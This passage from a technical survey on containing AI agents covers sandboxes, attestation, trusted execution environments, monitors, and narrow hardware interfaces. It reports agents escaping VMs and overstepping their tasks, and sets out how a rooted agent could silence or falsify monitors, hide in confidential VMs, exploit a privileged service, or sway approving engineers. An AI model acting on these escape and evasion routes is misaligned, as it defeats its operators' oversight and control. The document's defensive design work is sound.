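3. Further rules blocked outgoing connections from the laboratory's servers themselves, in case a request slipped past the first two layers.
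4. A permit service let an agent start only if it was running inside the test network. Its purpose was to prevent accidents, such as a researcher starting an agent on a laptop, and the team did not count it as a defence against attack.

A program checked the most important network route every 60 seconds and restored it if necessary. The team later found a small gap in the firewall's rules that could have let an agent send one-way messages to the host. They report that no agent got out.

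The agents in this study ran on an open-weight model that fits on one GPU, and they were skilled at attacking applications and operating systems, not hypervisors. All four layers depend on the hypervisor, which was the same combination of QEMU and KVM that the GPT-5.6-Cyber agent defeated. An agent with root on the host could delete the firewall's rules. For a more capable agent, at least one layer should therefore run on separate equipment that the host has no authority to change.

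ClawLess, by Lu and colleagues, makes an even more pessimistic assumption, that any agent can carry out sophisticated attacks and will eventually turn malicious because it reads so much untrusted material. Their design runs the agent inside a gVisor-style user-space kernel and checks the agent's system calls against a written policy.

The policy divides the system into three zones: the monitor, the agent, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes. An inner zone can never have more permissions than the one around it. The agent can't run a downloaded script itself, only pass it to the sandbox. The agent can use a password to log in to a service but can't read the password, so it can't leak it.

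Permissions can also change with what the agent has done. One rule reads, in simplified form,

read(sensitive file) ⇒ □ ¬ write(network),

where □ means "from then on" and ¬ means "not". Once an agent has read a sensitive file, it can no longer send anything out. Until then it can use the network freely. A fixed policy would have to forbid one or the other from the start.

Before the agent runs, a solver program checks whether the configuration breaks any of the rules. If a developer lets the agent run scripts directly, for example, the solver reports the contradiction. This catches the kind of mistake that Marchand and colleagues planted in their easier tasks, but the check proves only that the written permissions are consistent. ClawLess assumes that gVisor and the hardware contain no flaws, which Lu and colleagues admit is never true in practice. It also leaves out attacks that exploit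 the processor's internal workings. The paper reports no tests of speed or of resistance to attack.

Neither design would automatically have prevented the incident at OpenAI. A ClawLess policy could have allowed agents to use Artifactory, and no rule about files and connections would have revealed the flaws in it. The second layer's stock of downloaded files comes closer to a solution, because an agent can't reach the internet through a relay that has no route to it.

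### Bad configuration, or patching that is too slow?

People have drawn two conclusions from these cases. One is that the sandboxes were badly maintained and that better maintenance would have contained the agents. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) takes this view in its headline, which calls for better maintenance of virtual machines and operating systems. The other conclusion is that agents now find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can repair them, so even well-maintained sandboxes will fail.

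Much evidence supports the first view. OpenAI gave many agents the same login, let a run continue after an alert, and had a server with a publicly known kernel flaw. Hugging Face's worker could read a credential it should not have had. At Trail of Bits, Debian 12 was missing fixes that already existed. Even in the third set-up, the escape needed four flaws in combination, and a current kernel would have removed one of them, although the agent might have found a substitute.

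But good practice has become harder to achieve. The first kernel flaw that the Trail of Bits agent used had been public for a few weeks. Nobody had released an exploit for it, so the agent wrote one and was testing it within about an hour. Many organisations take weeks to install an update, and restarting shared servers for a new kernel interrupts their users' work. One of the bugs in the networking library had no official number, so an operator who followed security notices would not have known to fix it.

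Another case shows the same delay. On 27 July, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. The escape used a flaw that Linux developers had fixed in mid-June. Anthropic has since moved the agent to its cloud by default, but people who run it on their own computers remain exposed.

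Keeping software up to date does not stop every attack, because agents can also exploit flaws that have no fix yet. Agents at OpenAI exploited several flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about, and three of the four flaws in the last Trail of Bits escape were new. Operators can make such flaws less useful by giving agents fewer services to attack, less time to work and a fresh sandbox for each task.

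The first view explains most of what went wrong, and the second explains why correcting those mistakes may not be enough. I would give the second more weight for agents that are good at hacking and run in large numbers, because when thousands of agents are looking for a new flaw, finding one can be enough. For a single coding assistant with an ordinary task, a patched virtual machine with few features still removes most of the routes agents have used.

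The host's kernel should get the fastest updates, whichever sandbox an operator chooses. Kernel flaws were involved in three of the four Trail of Bits set-ups, including Firecracker, and in the takeover of OpenAI's cluster.

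## What can secure boot, attestation and confidential computing guarantee?

A patched kernel protects a server only if the server loads it. Secure boot stops a machine from starting software that lacks an approved signature, and attestation lets another computer check what the machine loaded. Confidential computing protects data inside a processor or GPU from whoever runs the machine. These tools can limit what an agent gains by taking over a server, but they can't show whether the agent is behaving well. Confidential computing can also hide an agent's work from the people responsible for it.

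### From a root of trust to secure boot

The kernel can check its drivers, but another component has to check the kernel, and a third has to check that one. The chain ends at a root of trust, a component whose correct behaviour is assumed and on which the rest of the machine's security depends. Manufacturers usually build it into a chip as a small program or key that nobody can change afterwards.

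*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the root of trust in the H100, a data-centre GPU. The root of trust is on the chip and relies on a key that NVIDIA fixes in the hardware. It verifies the GPU's identity and firmware. The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.

Secure boot applies the same idea to the whole server. The motherboard stores certificates from approved software makers, such as Microsoft and Red Hat. At start-up, its firmware checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The kernel and its drivers then have to pass similar checks. Start-up halts if the bootloader's signature is bad, but a driver that fails its check may only be disabled.

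An agent with root could still write a modified kernel to the disk, but secure boot would prevent the server from starting it. However, secure boot accepts any signed version that nobody has revoked, including an old kernel with a known flaw. It also depends on the layers beneath it, and NVIDIA's researchers found that a compromised management controller could turn secure boot off.

### Recording what the machine loaded

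Secure boot only accepts or rejects software. Measured boot keeps a record, which another computer can inspect later. Before each component runs, the one before it calculates the component's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The fingerprints go into a register in a security chip. Software can add to this register but cannot overwrite it, and only a restart clears it. Each addition follows the rule

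new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end.

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows how the chain works. Instead of using a real hash function, it multiplies the old value by 3, adds the component's fingerprint and keeps the last two digits. The table compares a normal start-up with one in which someone has altered the bootloader.

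| Component | Normal fingerprint | Register | Fingerprint after tampering | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Bootloader | 42 | 93 | 43 | 94 |
| Kernel | 68 | 47 | 68 | 50 |

The final value is 50 instead of 47, although the kernel is the same. The altered bootloader can't remove its own fingerprint, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. It could report a false fingerprint for the kernel to cancel the difference. This is easy in the toy version, where a fingerprint of 65 brings the register back to 47. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, the bootloader would have to find an input that produces one particular value out of 2²⁵⁶, which is far beyond what any computer can do.

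Attestation lets a remote computer, the verifier, check this record. The verifier first sends the machine a new random number. The security chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the machine from reusing a statement signed before the tampering. The verifier then checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the register's value matches an expected value.

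Processors with confidential computing have their own form of attestation, which also covers the version of their internal software. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how customers compare a machine's report with a signed reference. After Intel discloses a flaw, customers can use this comparison to find machines that still lack the update.

The verifier has to run on a machine the agent doesn't control. Someone also has to keep the list of expected values current, because every legitimate update to the firmware or kernel changes the measured values. If the list is out of date, the verifier rejects healthy servers, and staff may get used to overriding it.

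### What an attestation leaves open

Genuine software can have flaws. The server from which OpenAI's agents took over a cluster in July 2026 ran a version of Linux with a published flaw. Attestation could have confirmed which version the server ran, but this would have helped only if the verifier was set to reject that version. A verifier can't be set to reject a version because of a flaw that nobody knows about.

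Measured boot also records only the start-up. If an agent breaks into the kernel later, the register keeps its old value and the machine can still produce a valid attestation. In the GPUBreach attack, researchers changed an instruction in an NVIDIA library after the GPU had loaded it, which a record of the start-up would not show. Restarting servers regularly removes changes that exist only in memory, but it interrupts jobs and does not fix the flaw that allowed them.

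An attestation also does not show how an agent will behave. An operator can include the agent's program and the model's weights in the record to confirm that the machine loaded the approved agent. But the same agent acts differently depending on what it reads. A hidden instruction in a web page reaches the agent as ordinary input and changes none of the files in the record.

### Trusted execution environments

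Confidential computing means running programs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, cover part of a program, while others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, cover whole virtual machines. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

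The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that software cannot read. TDX also marks which memory belongs to a confidential virtual machine. According to Intel (2026), a hypervisor that tries to read this memory gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. The hypervisor can still overwrite the memory, but the processor detects the change when the virtual machine next reads it. A hostile host can therefore disrupt a confidential virtual machine but should not be able to read its memory or change it unnoticed.

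The H100 extends this protection to GPU work if the server's processor supports TDX, SEV-SNP or Arm's equivalent. Before sending any data, the virtual machine should check the GPU's own attestation. It then encrypts the data and places it in ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it internally, does the calculation and encrypts the result before returning it. Intel now offers TDX Connect, an encrypted link between the processor's TEE and the GPU's that allows secure direct memory access.

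### Who is protected from whom?

Confidential computing mainly protects a workload from its host, but containing an agent requires protecting the host from the workload. An ordinary virtual machine already provides that protection. Making the virtual machine confidential also protects the agent from the host, without closing the usual escape routes.

Confidential computing also makes the agent harder to monitor. The hypervisor can search an ordinary virtual machine's memory for a hidden mining program, but it can't search a confidential virtual machine's memory this way. It can still monitor network traffic, disk activity and processor use. The operator can still use the hypervisor to shut the virtual machine down, but has less evidence for deciding when to do so.

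An agent that administers a host could start a confidential virtual machine whose contents no other administrator can read. This follows from the design, not from a reported incident, but it is a good reason to make permission to create such machines a separate privilege. If an agent needs to run in one, the operator can require it to send its traffic through a relay outside the machine that records the requests.

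A TEE is more useful when it holds something valuable and the agent is outside it. The table assumes that an agent has gained root on the host and that the TEE works as designed.

| Inside the TEE | What the agent can't do | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Copy the keys | Ask for signatures, if the service accepts its requests |
| Model weights | Copy the weights from memory | Send the model questions, or stop it |
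| A monitor | Change the monitor's code or forge its signature | Withhold or falsify the events it receives, or stop it |

The owner of model weights can protect them by encrypting them and releasing the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. The weights are then readable only inside the TEEs of the processor and GPU. TEEs are well suited to this because they are meant to keep out an untrusted cloud provider, and an agent that controls the host is in almost the same position.

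A monitor benefits less because, although the agent can't alter the monitor's program, the host decides when that program runs and supplies most of its information. By the rule for monitors, events that pass through a kernel the agent controls remain in doubt, wherever the monitor's code is stored. The monitor should at least send signed messages to another machine at regular intervals, so that silencing it raises an alarm.

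### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs. Each relied on a cheap, home-made interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access to the motherboard, with a board costing under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory | The barrier around protected memory |
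| WireTap | Physical access, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory | The secrecy of SGX's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and a modified kernel, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; NVIDIA's GPU attestation indirectly | The secrecy of protected memory and of Intel's attestation keys |

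WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a trade-off in how servers encrypt memory. Early versions of SGX protected a small amount of memory with a stronger method. To protect about a terabyte without slowing the server too much, manufacturers chose a method that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. Someone who can watch data moving to and from memory can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. Battering RAM instead manipulates the memory signals to reach data that should be inaccessible. KU Leuven, where some of its developers work, says the attack leaves no trace and bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD made after the same team's 2024 BadRAM attack.

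Losing an attestation key is worse than losing one machine's data, because an attacker can use the key to forge attestations for other machines. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted such a key from SGX. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted one from a newer machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With it, they could falsely attest that any computer was a genuine TDX machine. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran unprotected GPU work while passing the checks.

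Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, because both say that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

Schneier objects that physical access is the very threat TEEs are supposed to protect against. In its technical documentation, however, Intel promises protection against software that tries to read, alter or replay protected memory, but only partial secrecy against physical attacks and no protection against someone who physically restores old data. The manufacturers are therefore consistent, but customers who chose a TEE because they distrust the cloud provider have a real problem, since the provider's staff can open the servers. Chuang and colleagues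 found the same problem in blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own hardware.

Unlike a human attacker, an agent can't insert a circuit board. With root on a server, it could do the software part of TEE.fail, which is modifying the kernel, but it would need a person to do the physical part. If the servers are in a locked data centre with trusted staff, these attacks do little to weaken a TEE's protection against an agent.

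The main exception is a stolen attestation key. Whoever holds one can forge attestations without going near the machine it came from, so a physical attack elsewhere could undermine the checks an operator relies on. Some services that use TEEs now verify that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only processors on a fixed list. An operator who owns its servers can easily keep such a list.

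Attacks that need only software are more relevant to agents, and manufacturers respond to them. In August 2025, Intel released microcode updates for flaws in some Xeon 6 processors that could let an attacker gain extra privileges when SGX or TDX was in use (Intel, 2025). Other leaks are harder for manufacturers to fix themselves. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred data from confidential virtual machines by observing the shared cache and timing. Intel leaves developers to defend against this, as AMD does for leaks through performance counters, so a customer's protection depends on every program inside the virtual machine.

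### Attesting an agent's behaviour

Two proposals for supercomputers from late 2026 are attempts to extend these ideas from machines to the agents that use them. Both are meant to limit the harm an agent can do after hidden instructions have redirected it.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which checks what an agent does against what its task should require. Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may send. A user can write the profile, choose a template or let a language model derive it from the task description. A small program in each server's kernel records when the agent opens files, starts programs or uses the network. AEGIS signs these records and sends them to a central verifier once a second.

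The verifier also compares agents with one another and can flag a possible covert channel if one agent writes a file and another soon reads it. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it through Slurm, or end it and revoke the agent's credentials.

In tests on one server, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, typically half a second after the attack began. By then the agent had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough to contain a 256-bit encryption key (32 bytes). AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 ordinary actions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

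AEGIS uses "attestation" more loosely than hardware makers do. Its evidence comes from software, with no hardware root of trust, and is reliable only if the kernel has not been compromised. An agent that gains root on the server could falsify the records before AEGIS signs them. Measured boot could confirm that the server started with the right kernel, but not that the kernel stayed intact. Another weakness is that AEGIS permits anything the profile doesn't restrict, so Li and colleagues recommend that people review profiles when the stakes are high.

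The other proposal, Enclawed, does use hardware. Metere (2026) describes it in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, on behalf of the company that sells it. Before an agent can start a job, a gate checks the command against a written policy and blocks it if the policy forbids it or the gate cannot fully interpret it. Once the job starts, a supervisor program runs alongside each of its processes. Each process may continue only while it holds a lease, a permission that expires after a few seconds.

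Coordinator programs on different machines vote to grant the leases. To renew a lease, the supervisor sends a message signed by a small USB device attached to the server. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease runs out and kills it if the device reports tampering.

In one test, removing the device led the supervisors to kill all 16 processes of a running simulation, the first within 0.3 seconds. In another, all 16 processes paused about three seconds after two of the four coordinators were lost, and resumed when the coordinators came back. A separate experiment used 16 agents, some of which received planted instructions to start forbidden jobs. Over five runs, the gate blocked all 24 forbidden launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

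The hardware protects less than the product's description suggests. The device holds keys and signs messages, but the supervisor is ordinary software running under the same account as the job. Anyone with that account, or with root, can stop the supervisor and leave the job running. The coordinators would detect the missing messages and remove the server from the group, but they could not stop the job. Metere acknowledges this and suggests running the supervisor under a separate account, which requires the administrative privileges that Enclawed otherwise avoids.

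Enclawed also does not check results. In the best of three runs, only five of the 16 agents correctly reported the pressure their own simulation had calculated, and every wrong answer came from a permitted job.

| | AEGIS | Enclawed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | A program in each server's kernel | Signed messages from each process's supervisor |
| Hardware root of trust | None | A USB device that holds keys |
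| Who can defeat it on a server | Anyone with root | Anyone with root or the job's account |
| Measured cost | About 0.04% of processor time for the verifier; in the worst case, opening files took 24% longer and reading them 28% longer | No measurable slowdown of the calculation, but about 3 seconds of extra start-up per job |
| What the developers built and tested | The monitoring and verification, on one server | The whole system, on one PC with one device; the agent experiment used keys stored in software |
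| What remains untested | How quickly Slurm stops a job after an alert; larger clusters, which the developers only simulated | Jobs spread over several servers, each with its own device |

Enclawed's start-up adds less than 0.1% to the running time of an hour-long job, but it added about a fifth to a 12.6-second test job. The single device could sign only about 20 messages a second, so when roughly 28 processes needed new leases at once, eight of them paused for about a second. A busy server would therefore need several devices.

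## How can an agent be given hardware access within limits?

AEGIS and Enclawed check an agent's actions against a list of what its task allows. An operator can go further and replace the agent's command line with only a few named operations, such as "set the power limit", each with a fixed range. TuxBot, a research system from May 2026, tunes running Linux servers this way. This limits the damage from mistakes and hijacking, but someone has to choose the ranges well, because settings inside a range can still slow a program badly.

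An agent might be asked to lower the electricity use of a cluster of 64 GPUs that answer users' requests with a language model. Changing a GPU's power limit requires root access, so the quickest solution is to give the agent a root command line on every server. But the agent could then also stop the monitoring software, read other users' data and load code into the kernel, none of which it needs to do to save electricity.

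### A command line with rules, or a few named operations

An operator can add rules to a command line, for example by forbidding certain commands or protecting certain files, but a command line offers many ways to do the same thing. Li and colleagues, who compared coding agents with operating systems, found that when an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command line, because the check applied only to the file tool. The operating system's own permissions apply to every command, but root overrides most of them.

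An agent with a command line can also do damage without hostile intent. In *TuxBot*, Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a terminal to speed up a database. The agent took processor cores offline, let much more unsaved data build up in memory, switched the machine's performance profile and changed how the disks schedule their work. These changes affect every program on the machine.

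Pirch and colleagues recommend narrow interfaces for privileged operations, by analogy with operating systems. An ordinary program can write to a disk only through a system call, and the kernel controls the call's form and arguments. In their analogy, the model is the untrusted user, its tools are the system calls, and the software that runs the agent is the kernel.

The researchers used the comparison to look for nine standard protections in four OpenClaw-type agents, then tried 16 attacks on each agent. A kernel monitor recorded whether each attack had actually worked, and they reset the virtual machine after every attempt. OpenClaw failed against all 16 attacks, NemoClaw against 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot against seven each. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which blocked four of the five attacks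 on the host's files, passwords and settings.

The results apply to the recommended default settings, and the researchers did not measure how much the protections reduce speed. They warn that users tire of approval requests and start granting too much. Some of the agents have stricter settings, but choosing them takes expert knowledge.

### How TuxBot tunes a running server

While a program runs, TuxBot adjusts Linux settings such as how long a program may use a processor core before another gets a turn, and how far an idle core may power down. Every five seconds, it collects measurements, including processor load, power draw, performance counters and, if available, the program's response times. A fast, cheap language model uses these measurements to suggest the next change. Every few tens of seconds, a slower model reviews a longer history and revises the overall strategy.

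TuxBot's models cannot change anything directly. They fill in a form that lists the settings they may change, and an ordinary program called the validator checks the answer. The validator rejects unlisted settings and disallowed values, and it accounts for some of the dependencies between settings. If a change fails, the previous settings stay in force. TuxBot records the model's stated reason for each change and restores the machine's original settings at the end of the session.

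Liargkovas and colleagues tested TuxBot on 13 workloads, mostly with eight settings. Tuning improved performance by an average of 72.5% over Linux's defaults, and a session cost about $0.20 in model fees. Most of that average comes from two databases, Masstree and Silo, whose 99th-percentile response times fell by a factor of about 20. Without those two, the published figures give an average gain of about 10%. Nine workloads improved by more than 5%, and the other four stayed within 5% of the default.

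The tests also show that checking each setting's range doesn't prevent harmful changes. MLOS, the best of the conventional tuning programs compared with TuxBot, sent its changes through the same validated interface, yet it raised the search program Xapian's slowest-1% response time from 0.05 seconds to about 80. In a test with the memory cache Memcached, MLOS set the processor's minimum speed above its maximum, although each number was acceptable by itself. TuxBot avoided such failures because its models were better at choosing settings that work together. An operator can't count on that if the model is confused or hijacked, so the interface also needs to measure the effect of each change and undo harmful ones.

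TuxBot has other weaknesses:

- Tuning happens on a live service, so users notice bad guesses. In a typical run, about 17% of the five-second periods were worse than with the default settings, compared with 29% for MLOS. These figures leave out Xapian and Memcached, where MLOS did worst.
- It tunes for one program at a time and does not weigh the effect on others that share the machine.
- It suits long-running services with steady demand, because it reacts too slowly to sudden bursts.
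- Its memory of earlier sessions can mislead it. With the single most similar session as a guide, it did worse than with no memory at all, whereas a summary of three sessions helped.

The researchers did not test whether someone could hijack TuxBot through the text it reads.

### What the kernel's verifier checks

TuxBot changes existing settings, but SchedCP and MorphSched let an agent write new kernel code, so no list of permitted values can cover what the agent might produce. The main safeguard is the kernel's eBPF verifier. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that, for all possible inputs, a program uses only permitted memory, has bounded paths, and finishes.

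The verifier follows each path through the program and tries to show that every step is safe. When its usual methods fail, a newer technique turns the question into logic. Let *P* be the condition for reaching a step and *C* the condition that makes the step safe. The step is safe if

*P* ∧ ¬*C*

can never be true, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Suppose a program reads item *i* from a list numbered 0 to 9, and reaches that step only if *i* is between 0 and 7. An unsafe read would need a number that is between 0 and 7 but also outside 0 to 9, which is impossible, so the kernel can accept the step.

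The checking code can contain mistakes too. *Keel* reports errors that would have let an attacker get an unsafe program accepted with a forged proof, and presents a formally verified checker.

Most known eBPF flaws are outside the verifier. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected flaws from kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public vulnerability records. The largest share arose while programs were running, for instance when two parts of the kernel used the same object at once or one part used it after another had discarded it. A program that passes the verifier still calls kernel functions, which the verifier does not prove correct. The study counts only known flaws, so it can't show how many remain in each part.

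The verifier also does not check whether a program does its job fairly. A scheduler can use memory correctly and make every decision in microseconds while almost never running the monitoring software. Linux can remove a scheduler that leaves a program completely stalled, but this safeguard does not catch one that slows a monitor by giving it very little processor time. SchedCP and MorphSched therefore need their own checks for starvation.

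The agent in the power example has no need to load code into the kernel, so its interface should not offer that operation.

### Checks around the interface

A narrow interface limits what an agent can request. The operator may also want to require a person's approval for some requests, or to refuse a request because of what the agent has just read.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a reference architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely. The agent has no direct connection to the cluster's controls and sends every request to a gateway, which checks both the operation and the values in the request. The values matter because changing the number of copies of a service is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. Kubernetes then applies overlapping rules, so a mistake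 in the gateway's configuration does not remove all protection.

How much the agent may do on its own depends on the risk. In production, it may read and may propose changes without approval, but a person has to approve direct changes, and the rules forbid deletions. An approval covers one exact request and then expires. If repairs to the same object keep failing, a circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the problem to a person.

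Podala Narasimha evaluated the design on paper, matching its seven layers of protection to ten kinds of threat and working through four attacks. The evaluation didn't measure how often attacks succeed or how much the checks slow the agent. The paper acknowledges that approvals delay repairs, strict network rules stop tools from fetching documentation, and someone has to keep many separate policies consistent. The rules also can't check whether a permitted action is wise. The design depends on each server's kernel being trustworthy, so an agent with root access to a server could undermine it.

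*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets rules that users and programs cannot override. Its system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and how far its output can be trusted. SEAgent also tracks how information moves between tools. One rule blocks any change of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unchecked text from outside. Under that rule, the power-saving agent could not change a power limit after reading a web page in the same round of work.

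SEAgent stopped every attack in two standard sets of prompt-injection tests. In one set, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39% of the time. The result depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. There were only two false alarms, both from a tool that looked up Wikipedia articles and was labeled "unchecked".

SEAgent's effect on performance depended on the kind of task. In short tasks that used its memory feature, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68%, the agent processed about 35% more text, and tasks that had taken two seconds took three to six. In longer tasks with several agents, SEAgent reduced the amount of text by a third or more because it did not carry the whole conversation forward. The tests on longer tasks left out the security rules, but checking those rules takes only a few thousandths of a second.

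Two of SEAgent's design choices do not suit hardware control. It allows any action that no rule covers, but a hardware interface should refuse such actions by default. Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent oversteps its task only when text from an outsider prompts it to, but OpenAI's agents overstepped theirs in 2026 without such text.

### Limits for the power-saving agent

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that operate networks and cloud services. It recommends a written contract for each level of autonomy, covering the permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, budgets, rollback and records. The contract for the power-saving agent can be quite short.

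The agent runs in a virtual machine on a separate computer, with no GPU and no login on the GPU servers. It sends requests to the power service, a small ordinary program that has root access to the servers and is the only program that changes their settings. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) describes a similar division of work for radio transmitters. A conventional algorithm sets the power and keeps the total within its limit, whatever the language model suggests. If the model fails, the algorithm continues with the last valid settings.

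The lowest power limit an agent may set has to be based on measurements. Luo and colleagues tested power limits on GPUs with a normal limit of 600 watts. When the model answered one request at a time, it was as fast at 400 watts as at 600. At 300 watts, its speed fell to about a third, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400. But when the model served four requests a second, it used 4% less energy per token at 300 watts than at 400. If the 64 GPUs are of this type, 400 watts is a sensible minimum, and the agent should need approval to go lower.

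The minimum power limit an agent should be allowed to set differs between chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) reports that, in a Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, lowering the limit per GPU from 1,200 to 1,000 watts did not change memory speed, while lowering it to 800 watts reduced memory speed by 15%. The paper also found that GPUs in a large training job should not manage their power separately, because the whole job waits for the slowest one. Meta instead lowers the limit together for all GPUs on the same power device.

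A limit on clock speed can work the same way. Kim and colleagues keep the GPUs that read users' prompts within a measured range of clock speeds. Below that range, answers might arrive too late. Their controller also limits how often it changes the clock speed, to avoid straining the driver.

The table gives one possible contract. The step sizes and times are illustrative, and an operator would adjust them after tests.

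| Part of the contract | Limit |
|---|---|
| What the agent may read | One-minute averages of power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, output and response times; no performance counters, job names or log text |
| Power limit | 400 to 600 watts, the same for all GPUs in a job |
| Clock limit | From a measured floor up to the normal maximum, the same for all GPUs in a job |
| Rate of change | One step every five minutes, of at most 25 watts or a similarly small change in clock speed |
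| Approval | An engineer must approve anything outside these ranges; each approval covers one change and expires after an hour |
| Automatic rollback | If response times or output get more than 10% worse for two minutes, the power service restores the last good settings; after two rollbacks in a day, the agent can only read |
| Outside meter | Sensors in the power panel, with records on a machine the agent cannot reach |
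| Stopping | Any engineer on call can cut off the agent and restore normal settings with one command; settings also return to normal an hour after the agent's last message |

The power service refuses requests outside the range and records them, since they may be a sign of trouble. For a permitted request, it moves gradually. If *c* is the current limit and *r* the requested one, the next limit is

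*c* + max(−25, min(25, *r* − *c*)).

Going from 600 to 400 watts therefore takes eight steps, or about 40 minutes, which leaves time to notice a problem. A rollback happens all at once, so the wiring must be able to supply all 64 GPUs at 600 watts, or 38.4 kilowatts. This may not be possible in every data centre, because many install more equipment than their power supply could run at full load.

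The meter should be in the power panel because Ardestani and colleagues found that the racks' own power supplies consistently read too high. Stopping the agent has to include restoring the settings, because the last power limit stays in force after the agent loses access.

### A mistake, an injection and a deliberate attempt

Suppose the agent mistakenly assumes that less power always means less energy and asks for 300 watts. The power service refuses because 300 watts is below the floor. Without the floor, the agent could have cut the model's speed to a third and raised the energy used per token, when its task was to lower it. A mistake inside the allowed range is harder to prevent. If a job starts to slow down below 500 watts, the agent reaches 475 on its fifth step, and users get slower answers for about two minutes until the service restores 500. A sudden rise in traffic could also trigger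 a rollback, but that only wastes some electricity.

The rollback depends on measuring the right thing. An overnight training job has no response times, so the service must track how much work each job completes. Otherwise the agent could slow the job for hours before anyone noticed.

Prompt injection through the agent's regular readings would be difficult because they are all numbers. The contract excludes job names and log text because other users could write instructions in them. Instructions could still reach the agent through a manual or a web page. An outsider who hijacked it that way could lower the power limit to 400 watts until the rollback reversed the change, but could not run programs or read data on the GPU servers.

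SEAgent's rule would prevent even that, but it would also block the agent whenever it has legitimately consulted a manual. Podala Narasimha instead proposes having one agent read untrusted text and pass a summary to another that can request changes, though the numbers in the summary could still be false. Ji and colleagues found that fixing an agent's steps in advance did not stop injected text from changing a value within one of them. The range limits are therefore necessary either way.

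An agent that wanted more computing power for its own job might try to slow other jobs. The contract leaves little room for this if the agent cannot submit jobs and the rollback protects each existing one. The agent also can't fake electricity savings, because the meter measures how much the cluster uses. The power limits would be a poor way to send secret messages. With one small step every five minutes, they would carry less than the one bit per second that the Orange Book accepted in most settings, even if the agent controlled every GPU separately.

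The agent's best way around these limits would be to exploit a flaw in the power service, which has root on every GPU server. If the agent took over the service, it could bypass every limit set there, though the meter and a remotely controlled power outlet would still work. The service's code should therefore be short enough for people to check thoroughly, and the service should accept only a few numbers as input. The agent might also try to persuade an engineer to approve wider limits. Making approvals expire keeps one careless decision from becoming permanent, but it doesn't help if engineers approve every request out of habit.

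No study has tested this contract. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose problems, but much less for agents that change configurations or run without supervision. An operator could at first let the agent only recommend settings, and compare its advice with meter readings for a few weeks before letting it make changes.

### Does a narrow interface give up too much?

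A disadvantage of narrow interfaces is that the agent can use only the operations their builders thought to include. Linux has more than 1,200 adjustable settings, and TuxBot's validator covers 41. The builders have to describe each setting and test its range, and they may leave out the one that matters most.

Restricting which hardware controls an agent can use can also reduce the benefits of giving it access. On the GPUs that Luo and colleagues tested, a model answering one request at a time drew about 420 watts, so a 400-watt limit would reduce power use by only about 5%. In most of the tests by Ma and colleagues, clock limits saved far more energy than power limits. An agent at NERSC, which offers only a power limit, would miss most of that saving. An agent that can only adjust settings also could not write new schedulers, as SchedCP and MorphSched do.

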